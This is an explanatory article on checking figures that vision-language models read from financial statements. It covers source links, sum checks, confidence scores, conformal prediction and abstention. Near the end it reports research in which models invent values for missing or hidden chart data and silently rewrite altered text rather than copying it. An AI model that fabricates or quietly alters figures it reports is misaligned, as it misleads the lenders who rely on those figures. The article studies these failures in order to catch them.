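A person can usually tell whether a figure is right by looking at where it appears on the page. In a loan file of several hundred pages, finding that place can take longer than checking the figure. A source link removes the search by pointing from the figure to the exact page region the model took it from. Software can run other checks without a person, such as testing whether the figures add up.

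### What to store with each figure

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes keeping a detailed record for every figure. For the borrower's costs, the record could look like this:

| Stored item | Borrower's costs |
|---|---|
| Document and page | income statement, page 1 |
| Region | corners of a box around the figure |
| Characters on the page | (692,400) |
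| Row and column headings | Costs; This year |
| Unit line | In thousands |
| Value | −692,400,000 |
| Conversion rule | brackets mean negative; multiply by 1,000 |
| Model | name and version |

The record should keep the original characters and the converted value in separate fields. If it held only a value with the wrong sign, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the model had dropped the brackets that mark a negative number or the software had ignored them. For the same reason, the conversion should never silently correct doubtful characters.

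Calculated figures also have to be traceable to their sources. The ratio of net debt to EBITDA may not appear on any page, in which case it can't have a link of its own. Instead, the software stores the formula with references to borrowings, cash and EBITDA, each of which has a link. A reviewer who doubts a ratio of 3.5 can open all three, and if someone corrects the EBITDA, the software recalculates everything that depends on it. An analyst who pastes the ratio into a spreadsheet as a bare number loses both the links and the recalculation. *Look as You Think* (2025) similarly ties each step of a model's written reasoning to a region of the source.

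During review, the software cuts out the linked region and shows it beside the extracted value. The crop has to include the row label, the column heading and the unit line. If a model wrongly reports 102,000 as this year's EBITDA and the crop shows only "102,000", the reviewer will confirm the wrong figure.

### Links that exist, links that fit and links that support the figure

A model may give no usable link to a figure's source, a link to the wrong place, or a link to a relevant passage that doesn't support the figure, such as a paragraph that discusses EBITDA without giving its value. Software can count missing links, but finding the other two problems requires comparing the figure with the linked page.

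Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs, which average about 41 pages. Each model had to answer and draw boxes around its evidence. A box counts as found if the area it shares with the correct box is at least half of the area the two cover together. A judging model also marked the answer, and how well the evidence supported it, from 0 to 5. The strictest score requires an answer mark of at least 4, along with either a support mark of at least 4 or at least 60 per cent of the essential boxes. Some of the results, on a scale of 100, were:

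| Model | Answer | Boxes found | Support | Answer and evidence both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 66.0 | 83.6 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 31.0 | 67.5 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 27.4 | 59.8 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 11.3 | 35.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 7.7 | 25.0 | 17.5 |

The answer column is an average mark and the last column is a share of questions, so one shouldn't be subtracted from the other. But if the judge gave whole marks, an average of 85.9 means that at least 65 per cent of Qwen3.6-Plus's answers earned a 4 or 5, and at most 27 per cent of those came with good evidence. For GPT-5.4, between 59 and 87 per cent of the answers that earned a 4 or 5 came with good evidence.

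Boxes in roughly the right place but with the wrong edges made up only 1 to 5 per cent of failures, while boxes on the wrong page or around the wrong item made up 35 to 52 per cent, so showing the reviewer a slightly larger crop would rarely help. Gemini's lead may be partly due to how the test was built, because the team used Gemini models to select the evidence.

*DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on single pages. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best general model tested, got both the answer and the box right on only 25.4 per cent of questions, averaged over seven sets of documents. Even when the researchers supplied the correct answer and asked only where the evidence was, the model often couldn't find it, scoring an average of 46.8 out of 100.

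Training made the model much better at pointing to its sources but did not make its answers more accurate. A Qwen3-VL-8B model trained on the team's examples raised its joint score from 9.4 to 37.0, while its average answer accuracy slipped from about 60 to 59 per cent. Answers can also improve without the citations improving. When Hebbia, which makes research software for investors, tested Claude Fable 5 on financial documents, answer accuracy rose by about 20 per cent in relative terms while citations matched about as often as before, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026). Anthropic published this as a customer story and gives no underlying scores. Still, a bank that upgrades its model for better answers shouldn't assume that the citations have improved too.

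#### Quoting instead of drawing boxes

Many models describe a location better in words than in coordinates. In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) asked six open models for their evidence as coordinates in one run and as word-for-word quotes in another.

Separate software divided each page into blocks, such as paragraphs and tables, and matched each quote to the most similar block. On 719 questions from the test by Ma and colleagues, the models found at most 8.1 per cent of the essential evidence when they gave coordinates and between 25.9 and 46.9 per cent when they gave quotes. With quotes, the share of good answers that had bad evidence fell from 82–97 per cent to 39–65 per cent. When asked for coordinates, Qwen3-VL-30B gave a usable box in 33.1 per cent of its responses. In most of the others, it answered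 the question and then named the page, section or table.

The software always returns a block, so even a quote that the model invented gets a plausible-looking link, which is dangerous in financial work. A bank can guard against this by requiring the quoted figure to appear, character for character, in the linked block. The method is also a problem for charts without a caption or printed values, because they contain nothing to quote.

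#### A link to the table is not enough

These tests accept a link to a whole table. In the borrower's case, a box around the income statement would count as correct whether the model had taken 120,000 or 102,000 from it. *FinRAGBench-V* (2025), a finance benchmark, also requires only the page and the block, and Ma and colleagues point out that it has no reference boxes for its questions. The published scores are therefore weak evidence about binding errors within a table, and accuracy for single cells is probably lower.

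Hiding the linked cell is one way to test whether the model used it. Ma and colleagues built their test this way, masking one piece of evidence at a time and keeping as essential only the pieces a model needed to answer. A bank could blank out the cell with 120,000 and ask for this year's EBITDA again. If the model still answers 120,000, it may have calculated the figure from revenue and costs, found it on another page or reproduced it from memory. The link would then show where the figure appears, which may not be where the model got it.

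### Sum checks

A sum check tests whether extracted figures satisfy the totals and identities that the document must obey. It needs no link, no second model and no reference answer. On the borrower's income statement, revenue minus costs must equal EBITDA:

| Misreading | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit in EBITDA | 812,400 − 692,400 = 120,000, not 129,000 | fails |
| Lost bracket on costs | 812,400 + 692,400 = 1,504,800, not 120,000 | fails |
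| Only EBITDA from the prior-year column | 812,400 − 692,400 = 120,000, not 102,000 | fails |
| All three figures from the prior-year column | 760,000 − 658,000 = 102,000 | passes |
| Unit scale missed for the whole table | 812,400 − 692,400 = 120,000 | passes |

The check catches a misread digit or sign because a single wrong figure always means the sum no longer matches the total. It can't detect a mistake that leaves the relationships between the figures intact, such as reading every figure from the wrong year or dropping three zeros from every amount.

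Checks on totals need to allow for rounding. If a table rounds every amount to the nearest thousand, the sum of $n$ items can differ from the printed total by up to $(n+1)/2$ thousand. With two items, such as revenue and costs, rounding can explain a difference of one thousand but not two.

One failed check doesn't show which figure is wrong. But in a table with totals for both rows and columns, a single wrong figure makes one row and one column fail, and the error is where they cross. The borrower's statement has no row totals, so a person would have to look at all three numbers.

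Other identities connect separate statements. *FinVerBench* checks its clean statements by confirming that assets equal liabilities plus equity, that net income is the same in the income and cash flow statements, and that closing cash matches the balance sheet. *FinRule-Bench* (2026) tests such rules with fixed code, which gives the same result every time, unlike a language model. Long reports also repeat amounts, so software can compare separate readings of the same figure. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (2025) shows an example from BHP's 2024 annual report, where the same amounts appear in three tables.

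#### A test on government accounts

*Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) used sum checks because there were no reference answers to compare against. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro images of 1,054 pages of accounts from the Indian state of Karnataka, then used software to test the totals at several levels of spending. Of 2,311 checks, 1,952 (84 per cent) passed.

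Checks that added up detailed items passed 80 per cent of the time, while checks that compared totals from two tables passed 96 per cent, probably because the latter checks each involved fewer figures. The software recorded the page and row of each failure, so people could go straight to the problem.

Each check covered several columns, and one wrong figure was enough to fail it, so the share of figures that were wrong could be much lower than the 16 per cent of checks that failed. Suppose a check involved 24 figures, such as five items and a total in each of four columns. If 99.3 per cent of figures were right and errors were independent, about 84 per cent of checks would pass.

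A table can pass the check and still contain errors, because two errors can cancel out or the model may change a doubtful figure to make the table add up. Ordinary software should therefore run the check after the model has finished, on the figures exactly as the model read them. A check can also fail because the borrower's accounts contain a mistake. In that case the model's reading should stand, with a note for the lender.

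### Catching the wrong column and the missed unit scale

People are poor at catching column errors by rereading. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) describes how someone who takes a number from the wrong column of a wide financial table tends to misread the table the same way again. The paper instead uses identities that run across the columns. In one table, for example, revenue spending plus capital spending had to equal the total, so a number from the wrong column would break the sum.

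The borrower's columns are years, so they can't be checked against a total. Some companies print the percentage change beside the two years, and checking against that works almost as well. The borrower's revenue grew by 6.9 per cent, but if a model swaps the columns, the calculated change is a fall of 6.5 per cent. The signs don't match, so the check detects the error.

Without such a column, the software can compare the heading above the figure with the period that the lender asked for. It should find the heading by its position on the page, because a model asked to write the heading can mislabel 102,000 as "This year", and the comparison will then pass. The software can also use position to check the unit scale, by looking for "in thousands" above the table or at the top of the page.

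#### Earlier accounts

Last year's accounts give the lender an independent set of figures for the prior year. They should match the prior-year column in the new accounts, and any difference points to a misreading or a restatement. They also help with this year's figures:

| Extracted EBITDA for this year | Compared with last year's 102 million | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 102 million (wrong column) | identical | suspicious |
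| 120,000 (missed scale) | 850 times smaller | clearly wrong |
| 129 million (wrong digit) | 26.5% higher | plausible, so missed |

Sum checks catch a wrong digit, and comparing figures with the borrower's earlier accounts catches the two errors that sum checks miss. The comparison fails if the model missed the unit scale in both years, because the two wrong figures will look consistent. A person should confirm the scale the first time a bank processes a borrower's accounts.

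#### XBRL values

For a listed company, the software can compare the number the model read with the XBRL tag. If the tag gives this year's revenue as 812,400,000, the comparison would catch a wrong digit, the wrong year or a missed scale. EBITDA usually has no standard tag because US accounting rules don't define it, so the lender would have to check the figures used to calculate it.

The comparison is most useful for untagged documents that repeat tagged figures, such as the slides a company shows investors.

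No published test appears to measure how many misreadings either comparison catches. *FinVerBench* comes closest to testing the comparison with earlier accounts, because one of its four groups of planted errors involves year-to-year changes.

### Reading the same chart many times

An unlabelled chart contains no printed number to compare with the output. One alternative is to ask the model again and see whether the answers agree. Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026), in *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, tested this with up to 20 readings per chart. The method has four steps:

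1. The model writes out the chart's data as a table, several times.
2. Software matches rows and columns across the tables by the similarity of their labels, so that "Revenue" and "Revenues" count as the same row. It drops labels that appear in fewer than a fifth of the tables.
3. For each cell, it takes the median, the middle value when the readings are in order.
4. It stops when further readings barely change the result.

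The median matters because one very wrong reading can distort an average. Suppose five readings of the borrower's EBITDA bar are 119,000, 120,000, 121,000, 123,000 and 12,000. The average is 99,000, but the median is 120,000. In the team's comparison with Llama 4 Scout, a single reading scored 30.41 out of 100, while the average of repeated readings scored 30.49 and the median 33.14.

The team drew the test's 1,000 charts from World Bank data and printed no values on them. The score credits each value according to how closely its label and number match the true ones.

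| Model | One reading | Repeated readings | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1.6 Flash | 35.08 | 43.17 | 8.09 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 52.91 | 56.23 | 3.32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30.41 | 33.14 | 2.73 |
| DePlot | 23.06 | 24.57 | 1.51 |
| TinyChart | 28.61 | 29.37 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.99 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.83 | – | – |

All five models improved with repeated readings, but choosing a better model made a much bigger difference. Repeated readings with Seed 1.6 Flash cost $14.63 for the whole test, while a single reading with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $11.09 and scored twice as high. The team didn't test whether repetition would improve Gemini's score.

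Most of the errors remained. In the models whose errors the team analysed, wrong values lowered scores by 19 to 40 points out of 100, and missing data points lowered them by 22 to 42. Repetition reduced the loss from wrong values by only 1.6 to 3.1 points for Qwen3-VL and Seed. For Llama 4 Scout, it recovered many missing data points but slightly increased the loss from wrong values.

#### Why repetition has a limit

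A reading can be split into three parts:

$$r_i = x + b + e_i$$

Here $x$ is the true value, $b$ is an error the model makes every time, and $e_i$ is an error that varies between readings. Taking the median of many readings removes most of $e_i$ but does not change $b$. If a model always places the top of the borrower's bar six pixels too high, 20 readings will cluster around 123,000, and their close agreement will make the figure look reliable.

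A large $b$ is likely because every reading starts from the same shrunken image and the same patches, and uses the same trained network. Berkane and colleagues warn that combining readings can reinforce a consistent mistake.

Studies of text questions confirm that a model can give the same answer repeatedly and be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers per question from each model. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 40 times on 77 per cent of difficult science questions with four options, and that answer was wrong for 48 per cent of these high-agreement questions. Clearly printed digits are much easier than these questions, so agreement on them should be more trustworthy. For a faint scan or a crowded chart, the reliability of agreement may be closer to what Ding found.

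### Combining different models

A different model has different training and often receives the image at a different size, so it should share fewer of the first model's mistakes. The best evidence for this comes from general text recognition. In *Consensus Entropy*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) combined the outputs of 24 vision models in every group of three, four and five, giving more weight to outputs that resembled the others. Groups of three beat their best member in 66 per cent of cases, and groups of five in 91 per cent. For groups of five, the average gain was a small but useful 17.8 points out of 1,000.

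On a legal test, by contrast, a majority vote was less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option in 87 per cent of cases on average.

The difference probably depends on how many likely wrong answers there are. A model that misreads a blurred 0 could write any of several digits, so two models that err will often disagree. A multiple-choice question may have one wrong answer that is especially likely. Financial tables can be similar, because a model that misses this year's EBITDA is most likely to report last year's. Combining models should therefore work better against wrong digits than against wrong columns, though no one appears to have tested this on financial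 pages.

#### Asking a second model to verify

A bank can check an extracted figure by showing a second model the page and the figure and asking whether the figure is right. It can also ask the second model to read the page without seeing the first model's answer, then use software to compare the two figures.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested both on 1,000 PDF pages whose transcripts people had graded. They measured how well each method identified the grade, using an F1 score out of 100:

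| Second model | Asked to judge | Asked to read again |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 36.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 39.8 | 51.0 |

Reading again worked better overall than judging the transcript, and the advantage was largest for the poorer transcripts. For nearly perfect transcripts, GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B did better as judges. The models are old and the grades cover whole pages, so the result may not hold for a current model that checks a single figure.

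Kim and colleagues found that a model marking another's answers overrates models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was especially strong when both models came from the same company. A second reader should therefore come from another company and receive the whole table, including headings. If it gets only a crop of the wrong cell, it will read 102,000 correctly and appear to confirm the error.

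### Using the PDF's own text

When a PDF has a text layer, code can extract "120,000" without recognising any digits from an image, but it still has to select the right number. No published study appears to compare this kind of extraction with vision models on financial statements.

The closest evidence comes from Patel and colleagues' tests on synthetic cheques. OCR combined with hand-written rules for finding each field got an F1 of 0.395, while the five commercial systems scored 0.857 to 0.928. The rules did better on amounts, at 0.721, but OCR from the same supplier reached 0.994 when GPT-4.1 chose the amount from the text. The rules were evidently picking the wrong text from OCR output that was accurate enough.

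That suggests using the model to choose the figure and the text layer to check its characters. *Beyond Top-K* describes a similar check for its test questions, using a script to confirm that each expected figure appears within one line of its expected position. In the borrower's case, a search of the page for "129,000" would find nothing, which would expose the wrong digit. The same search would miss the binding error, because "102,000" does appear on the page, in the prior-year column.

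Text layers can be wrong too. Aggarwal and colleagues found that the regional-language text in their PDFs often had faulty encoding, so it looked right on screen but became nonsense when software extracted it. This was one reason they gave the model page images. Some scans have a text layer that OCR software added later. Comparing a model's figure with that layer can reveal a disagreement, but the layer is only another reading of the same image.

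### Which checks catch which errors

In the table below, "caught" means the check should expose the error in nearly every case where a bank can run it properly, and "partly" means the result depends on the page or the model. The ratings for sum checks follow from the arithmetic. Most of the others are judgements, because few researchers have tested these checks on financial pages. The unit-scale column assumes the model missed the scale for the whole source table.

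| Check | Wrong digit | Lost bracket | Wrong column | Missed unit scale | Misjudged height of an unlabelled bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person views a crop with headings and unit line | caught | caught | caught | caught | partly |
| Search for the figure in a reliable text layer | caught | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| Sum check | caught | caught | partly | missed | missed |
| Column heading found by position | missed | missed | caught | missed | missed |
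| Comparison with earlier accounts | partly | caught | caught | caught | partly |
| Comparison with a correct XBRL value | caught | caught | caught | caught | partly |
| Repeated readings by one model | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| Independent reading by another model | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly |

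## When a system should decline to answer and pass a figure to a person

No single check catches every kind of misreading, and having a person check every figure would lose most of the savings from automation. The usual compromise is abstention, in which the system gives each figure a confidence score, accepts those that reach a threshold and passes the rest to a person instead of answering.

Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of figures that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. With $N$ figures, scores $s_i$ and a threshold $t$:

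$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{\#\{i : s_i \ge t\}}{N}, \qquad \text{risk}(t) = \frac{\#\{i : s_i \ge t \text{ and figure } i \text{ is wrong}\}}{\#\{i : s_i \ge t\}}$$

Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Suppose 3 per cent of 10,000 figures are wrong. A perfect score ranks all 300 errors last, so the risk is zero up to 97 per cent coverage and then climbs to 3 per cent at full coverage. A useless score spreads the errors evenly through the ranking, so the risk stays at 3 per cent whatever the threshold.

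*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) lists two properties that a confidence score needs. Raising the threshold for answering should steadily lower the error rate, and confidence should fall when the image gets worse.

### What a review is worth

Suppose a review costs \$4 and an undetected error costs \$200 on average. If a figure has a probability $p$ of being wrong, accepting it costs $200p$ on average. Reviewing it costs \$4, provided the reviewer finds any error. The bank should therefore review the figure when

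$$p \times C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{review}}, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{4}{200} = 2\%$$

Now suppose the system flags 1,000 of the 10,000 figures, and these contain 240 of the 300 errors. That leaves 60 errors among 9,000 accepted figures, a selective risk of 0.67 per cent. Flagging 1,000 figures at random would have caught about 30. The table compares this policy with the two extremes, first with perfect reviewers and then with reviewers who miss a quarter of the errors in front of them:

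| Policy | Errors left | Total cost | Errors left, a quarter missed | Total cost, a quarter missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 300 | $60,000 | 300 | $60,000 |
| Review the 1,000 flagged figures | 60 | $16,000 | 120 | $28,000 |
| Review everything | 0 | $40,000 | 75 | $55,000 |

With imperfect reviewers, the errors left after flagging double to 120, or 1.2 per cent of all figures. The selective risk is still 0.67 per cent, because it measures errors only among figures that nobody reviewed. A bank that tracks selective risk alone would overlook half its remaining errors.

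Reviewers who miss errors also raise the threshold. If they find only three quarters of errors, a review saves an average of \$150 per wrong figure instead of \$200, so it is worth \$4 only when $p$ is above 2.7 per cent.

The rule applies to each figure, not to the average. The 9,000 accepted figures have an average error rate of 0.67 per cent, but the rate among the least certain of them may be well above 2 per cent. If the next 500 figures in the ranking contain 20 errors, reviewing them costs \$2,000 and saves \$4,000, so the bank should flag them too.

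The cost of an error also varies. If a borrower is close to its debt limit and a misread EBITDA could cost \$20,000, the threshold drops to 0.02 per cent. Showing that a score is that reliable would take thousands of labelled examples, so a person should check that figure every time. For a figure that nobody uses in a calculation, an error might cost \$20, and the threshold would be 20 per cent.

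### Ranking and calibration

Applying the 2 per cent rule directly requires confidence scores that work as probabilities. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so when its confidence is 0.98, it is right about 98 per cent of the time. To measure the mismatch, researchers usually sort answers into ten bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. This average is called the expected calibration error, and it is zero for a perfectly calibrated system.

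Ranking correct figures above wrong ones is a separate property of a confidence score. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct figure has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a model gives every correct figure 0.99 and every wrong one 0.97, its AUROC is 1, but a bank that accepts anything above 0.95 accepts every error. The bank could find a cutoff that separates the two, such as 0.98, by testing the system on documents whose correct figures it already knows.

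*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) measured the calibration and ranking of confidence scores for GPT-4o's readings of invoices. Agreement among five readings was fairly well calibrated, with an error of 0.075, but ranked figures poorly, with an AUROC of 0.744. A score that combined many signals ranked them much better, at 0.928, but its calibration error was 0.199. Adjusting that score on labelled examples cut the error to 0.034 and left the ranking almost unchanged. A bank with labelled documents can therefore correct poor calibration by adjusting the score, but it needs better information to correct poor ranking.

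### Where a confidence score can come from

The simplest source of confidence is to ask the model how sure it is. Software can also use the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote, the agreement between repeated readings, or outside evidence such as OCR and failed checks. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, compared several of these for the Singaporean bank OCBC, using Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising order forms. The AUROCs from the two papers were:

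| Source of confidence | Kumar | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own statement | 0.69 | 0.55–0.74 |
| Average token probability | 0.71 | – |
| Agreement among five readings | 0.74 | 0.54–0.73 |
| Combined signals | 0.93 | 0.91–1.00 |

Averaging is probably one reason token probabilities did so badly. If a model writes a six-digit number one digit at a time, with a probability of 0.999 for five digits and 0.6 for the other, the average is 0.93, which looks safe. The lowest value, 0.6, shows that one digit is uncertain.

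Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, used the lowest token probability in each field and got AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.97. The first token's probability did much worse, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64 for index pages. *Can You Trust the Confidence?* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for printed documents, with the first token consistently beating the average. The kind of field may explain the conflict, because a misread digit in a long plot number is often not the first one. Financial figures are also strings of digits, so the lowest probability seems the better choice for them, but a bank should test both.

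Some commercial services don't reveal token probabilities. These probabilities are also likely to miss many binding errors, because a model that has chosen the wrong column can still assign a high probability to every digit in 102,000.

Agreement between repeated readings is a weak sign of accuracy because a model often repeats its mistakes. Berkane and colleagues found that charts with more disagreement between readings had less accurate results, but the correlation was only −0.30 to −0.37.

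The combined scores do better largely because they use evidence from outside the model. In Kumar's test, a score based only on how clearly OCR software could read the relevant text reached 0.896, slightly higher than the 0.880 for a score built from detailed token statistics. Kumar also had GPT-4o read each invoice twice, once to fill in a fixed list of fields and once to list whatever the page contained. The first method tends to produce values for fields that aren't there, and the second tends to miss small print, so disagreement between them is a sign that a value may be wrong.

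Jin and colleagues added signals that compare a value's position on the page with its position in similar past documents, and these contributed more than any other group. Agreement with a second model also helped. Arithmetic and format checks added little, because the wrong values were usually in a valid format. These checks should help more on financial statements, where most figures are part of a total. *SIEVES* (2026) reports that asking a model for visual evidence along with its answer also makes it easier to predict which answers to pass to a person.

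### How well current scores work on financial pages

Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding*, tested seven confidence methods on five open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. One method asks the model to rate its own answer. Four others train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations. The researchers trained the probes only on ordinary photographs, so finance was new to them. The results, in per cent, combine all five models:

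| Test | Answers right | Calibration error, self-rating | Wrong answers self-rated above 80% | Calibration error, best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinMME (charts and figures) | 41.8 | 50.1 | 86.7 | 8.6 |
| FinChart-Bench (charts) | 60.8 | 34.8 | 93.8 | 4.3 |
| MME-Finance, English | 44.8 | 49.1 | 91.0 | 12.4 |
| MME-Finance, Chinese | 34.5 | 58.1 | 88.5 | 13.7 |

About nine in ten wrong answers came with a self-rating above 80 per cent, so a bank that accepted every answer rated above that level would miss nearly all the errors.

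Models can also be confident about charts they haven't used. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced each FinMME chart with a random image, the first token stayed the same for 14,736 answers. Only 42 per cent of these answers were right, but the model rated its confidence in them at 0.91 on average. One probe trained to compare the model's state with and without the real image gave them an average of 0.49.

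The share of answers a bank could accept depended mostly on the model. On FinChart-Bench, a bank using the best probe for Qwen3-VL-8B could accept 49.6 per cent of the model's answers if it tolerated errors in 5 per cent of those it accepted, and 94.4 per cent if it tolerated errors in 20 per cent. At the 5 per cent limit, no method would let it accept more than about a tenth of any model's answers on FinMME or the English documents. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the best threshold using the same questions on which they measured the error rate.

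Invoice fields are easier to automate than chart questions. Jin and colleagues report these shares of accepted fields, in per cent:

| Documents | Self-rating, up to 10% errors | Combined signals and second model, up to 10% errors | Combined signals and second model, up to 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 0.1–1.6 | 49.4 | 28.1 |
| Synthetic invoices | 0.1–7.0 | 72.3 | 68.4 |
| Advertising orders | 0.1–2.9 | 70.8 | 41.3 |

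The models' mistakes limit these shares as much as the scores do. Gemini read only 54 per cent of the fields on the real invoices correctly, so even with a score that perfectly separated right readings from wrong ones, a system could have accepted no more than 60 per cent of its readings at a 10 per cent error rate. Even a 5 per cent error rate is far too high for a bank that follows the \$4 rule, because the bank should accept only figures with less than a 2 per cent chance of being wrong.

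Kumar reports 99.1 per cent accuracy at 80 per cent coverage, which can't be right as stated, because only 73.3 per cent of all the readings were correct. Even if the accepted 80 per cent included every correct reading, its accuracy would be at most 91.6 per cent. The paper's abstract gives the same 99.1 per cent for the "top confidence band", which must be a smaller group.

No published study appears to report calibration on financial pages for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, though more capable models may give better confidence scores. *Can You Trust the Confidence?* tested seven models on documents degraded in 20 ways and found that their calibration ranged from near-perfect to severely overconfident. Within the Claude family, the more capable models gave better confidence scores. Adding OCR text to the image also helped.

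### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. Suppose a bank has 999 past figures with known answers and wants a 98 per cent guarantee:

1. For each past figure, software measures how unlikely the model found the right answer.
2. It sorts these 999 values and takes the 980th smallest as the cutoff.
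3. For a new figure, it keeps every candidate answer whose value is at or below the cutoff. The set might be just 120,000, or both 120,000 and 129,000.

If the new figure comes from the same mix of documents as the old ones, its value is equally likely to fall in any of 1,000 positions among them. It therefore has a 98 per cent chance of falling in the first 980. In general, as *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) sets out, the set $C(X)$ for a new input $X$ with the true answer $Y$ satisfies

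$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the error rate the bank allows. The guarantee holds however bad the model is. But a bad model gets large sets, and *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) points out that the guarantee doesn't make them small.

*Beyond Accuracy: Understanding Model Confidence in Key Information Extraction with Conformal Prediction* (Rombach and Mehdiyev, 2026) applies conformal prediction to photographed receipts. The model decides which field each word belongs to, such as the subtotal or the tip, so its mistakes are binding errors. With the tolerated error rate $\alpha$ at 2 per cent, the sets of candidate fields contained the right one 98.3 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of the sets held only one candidate. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 per cent, the average set held 12 candidates and none held only one, so every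 word would go to a person.

The guarantee applies on average over all words, so some fields can do worse than others. The sets contained the right field for 99.5 per cent of item prices but only 94.0 per cent of subtotals. Small error rates also add up over a document, and 41.4 per cent of receipts had at least one word whose set missed the right field. Nor does the guarantee apply separately to sets with a single candidate, which are the ones a bank would accept without review. In this test, 98.3 per cent of those sets were right.

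Jin and colleagues avoid the last problem with a related method, Learn-Then-Test, which chooses the threshold so that selective risk itself stays below a target with a stated level of confidence. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 2 per cent, a bank needs at least 149 independent accepted figures with no errors, and more if any are wrong.

#### New kinds of document

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means shuffling the old and new documents together wouldn't change their statistical pattern. A new accounting package, a different scanner or a first borrower from another country can break this assumption. The old figures then no longer show how the model behaves, and the true error rate can be much higher than the guaranteed one without any warning from the calculation.

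A threshold chosen on one set of documents can miss its accuracy target even on similar documents. Munim and colleagues chose a threshold that gave 99 per cent accuracy on index pages from one group of villages, but accuracy was 98.7 per cent on pages from other villages in the same district. With the stricter threshold that the deployed system uses, 5 of 15 villages were still below 99 per cent.

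Kumar trained a score on invoices and then applied it to shop receipts. It still ranked fields well, with an AUROC of 0.858, but its calibration error was 0.237. Recalibrating on receipts cut the error to 0.025. Kumar suggests that about 165 labelled fields are enough to recalibrate, but that appears to be the number held back for testing each time, and each recalibration used about 660.

In Jin and colleagues' system, a page with an unfamiliar layout lacks evidence from similar past documents, which lowers its score and makes review more likely. They consider new layouts rare at a bank that processes the same forms repeatedly, but such layouts are much more common among financial statements from hundreds of borrowers. A lender should therefore have people review every figure from a new type of document until it has enough labelled examples to set a threshold.

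### Questions with no answer on the page

A system can also abstain by answering that the page doesn't contain the figure. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *ChartHal*, tested this on 1,062 questions about scientific charts. Some asked for information the chart didn't contain, such as the borrower's EBITDA for a year that isn't plotted. Others had a false premise, such as asking why EBITDA fell when the chart shows it rising. The percentages of acceptable responses included:

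| Model | Missing information | False premise | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.62 | 49.52 | 58.58 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.77 | 19.05 | 50.63 |
| GPT-5 | 30.81 | 16.67 | 67.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.99 | 9.05 | 79.92 |
| o4-mini | 12.21 | 1.90 | 67.36 |

GPT-5-mini was the best at answerable questions but usually made something up when there was no answer. A bank that chose its model by accuracy on answerable questions would therefore have picked one of the worst at declining. More reasoning made almost no difference to GPT-5's overall score. These are 2025 models and GPT-4o graded the answers, so the results are a better guide to how models fail than to how often they fail now.

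Illegible values are harder to test because people may disagree about what is legible. Moured and colleagues found that models often invent values for the hidden parts of a chart. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, by Lee, Mohta and colleagues, reports a similar problem with text. The researchers altered words in 1,706 documents, and vision-language models frequently corrected or rewrote the altered text instead of copying it. Conventional OCR pipelines were barely affected. A model that corrects a smudged word may also fill in a smudged digit, and the result would look like any other figure.

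A system can also decline too often. In *VisionTrap* (2025), the model LLaVA correctly flagged 96.7 per cent of unanswerable questions, but it also labelled almost all of the answerable ones as unanswerable. Such a model saves little work, because it passes nearly every question to a person. One remedy is to ask each question in two versions, one answerable and one not, and give credit only if the model answers the first and declines the second. *Dr. No* (2026) uses a test of this kind. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) also checks whether the model correctly names the missing evidence. A reviewer who knows what is missing can ask the borrower for it.

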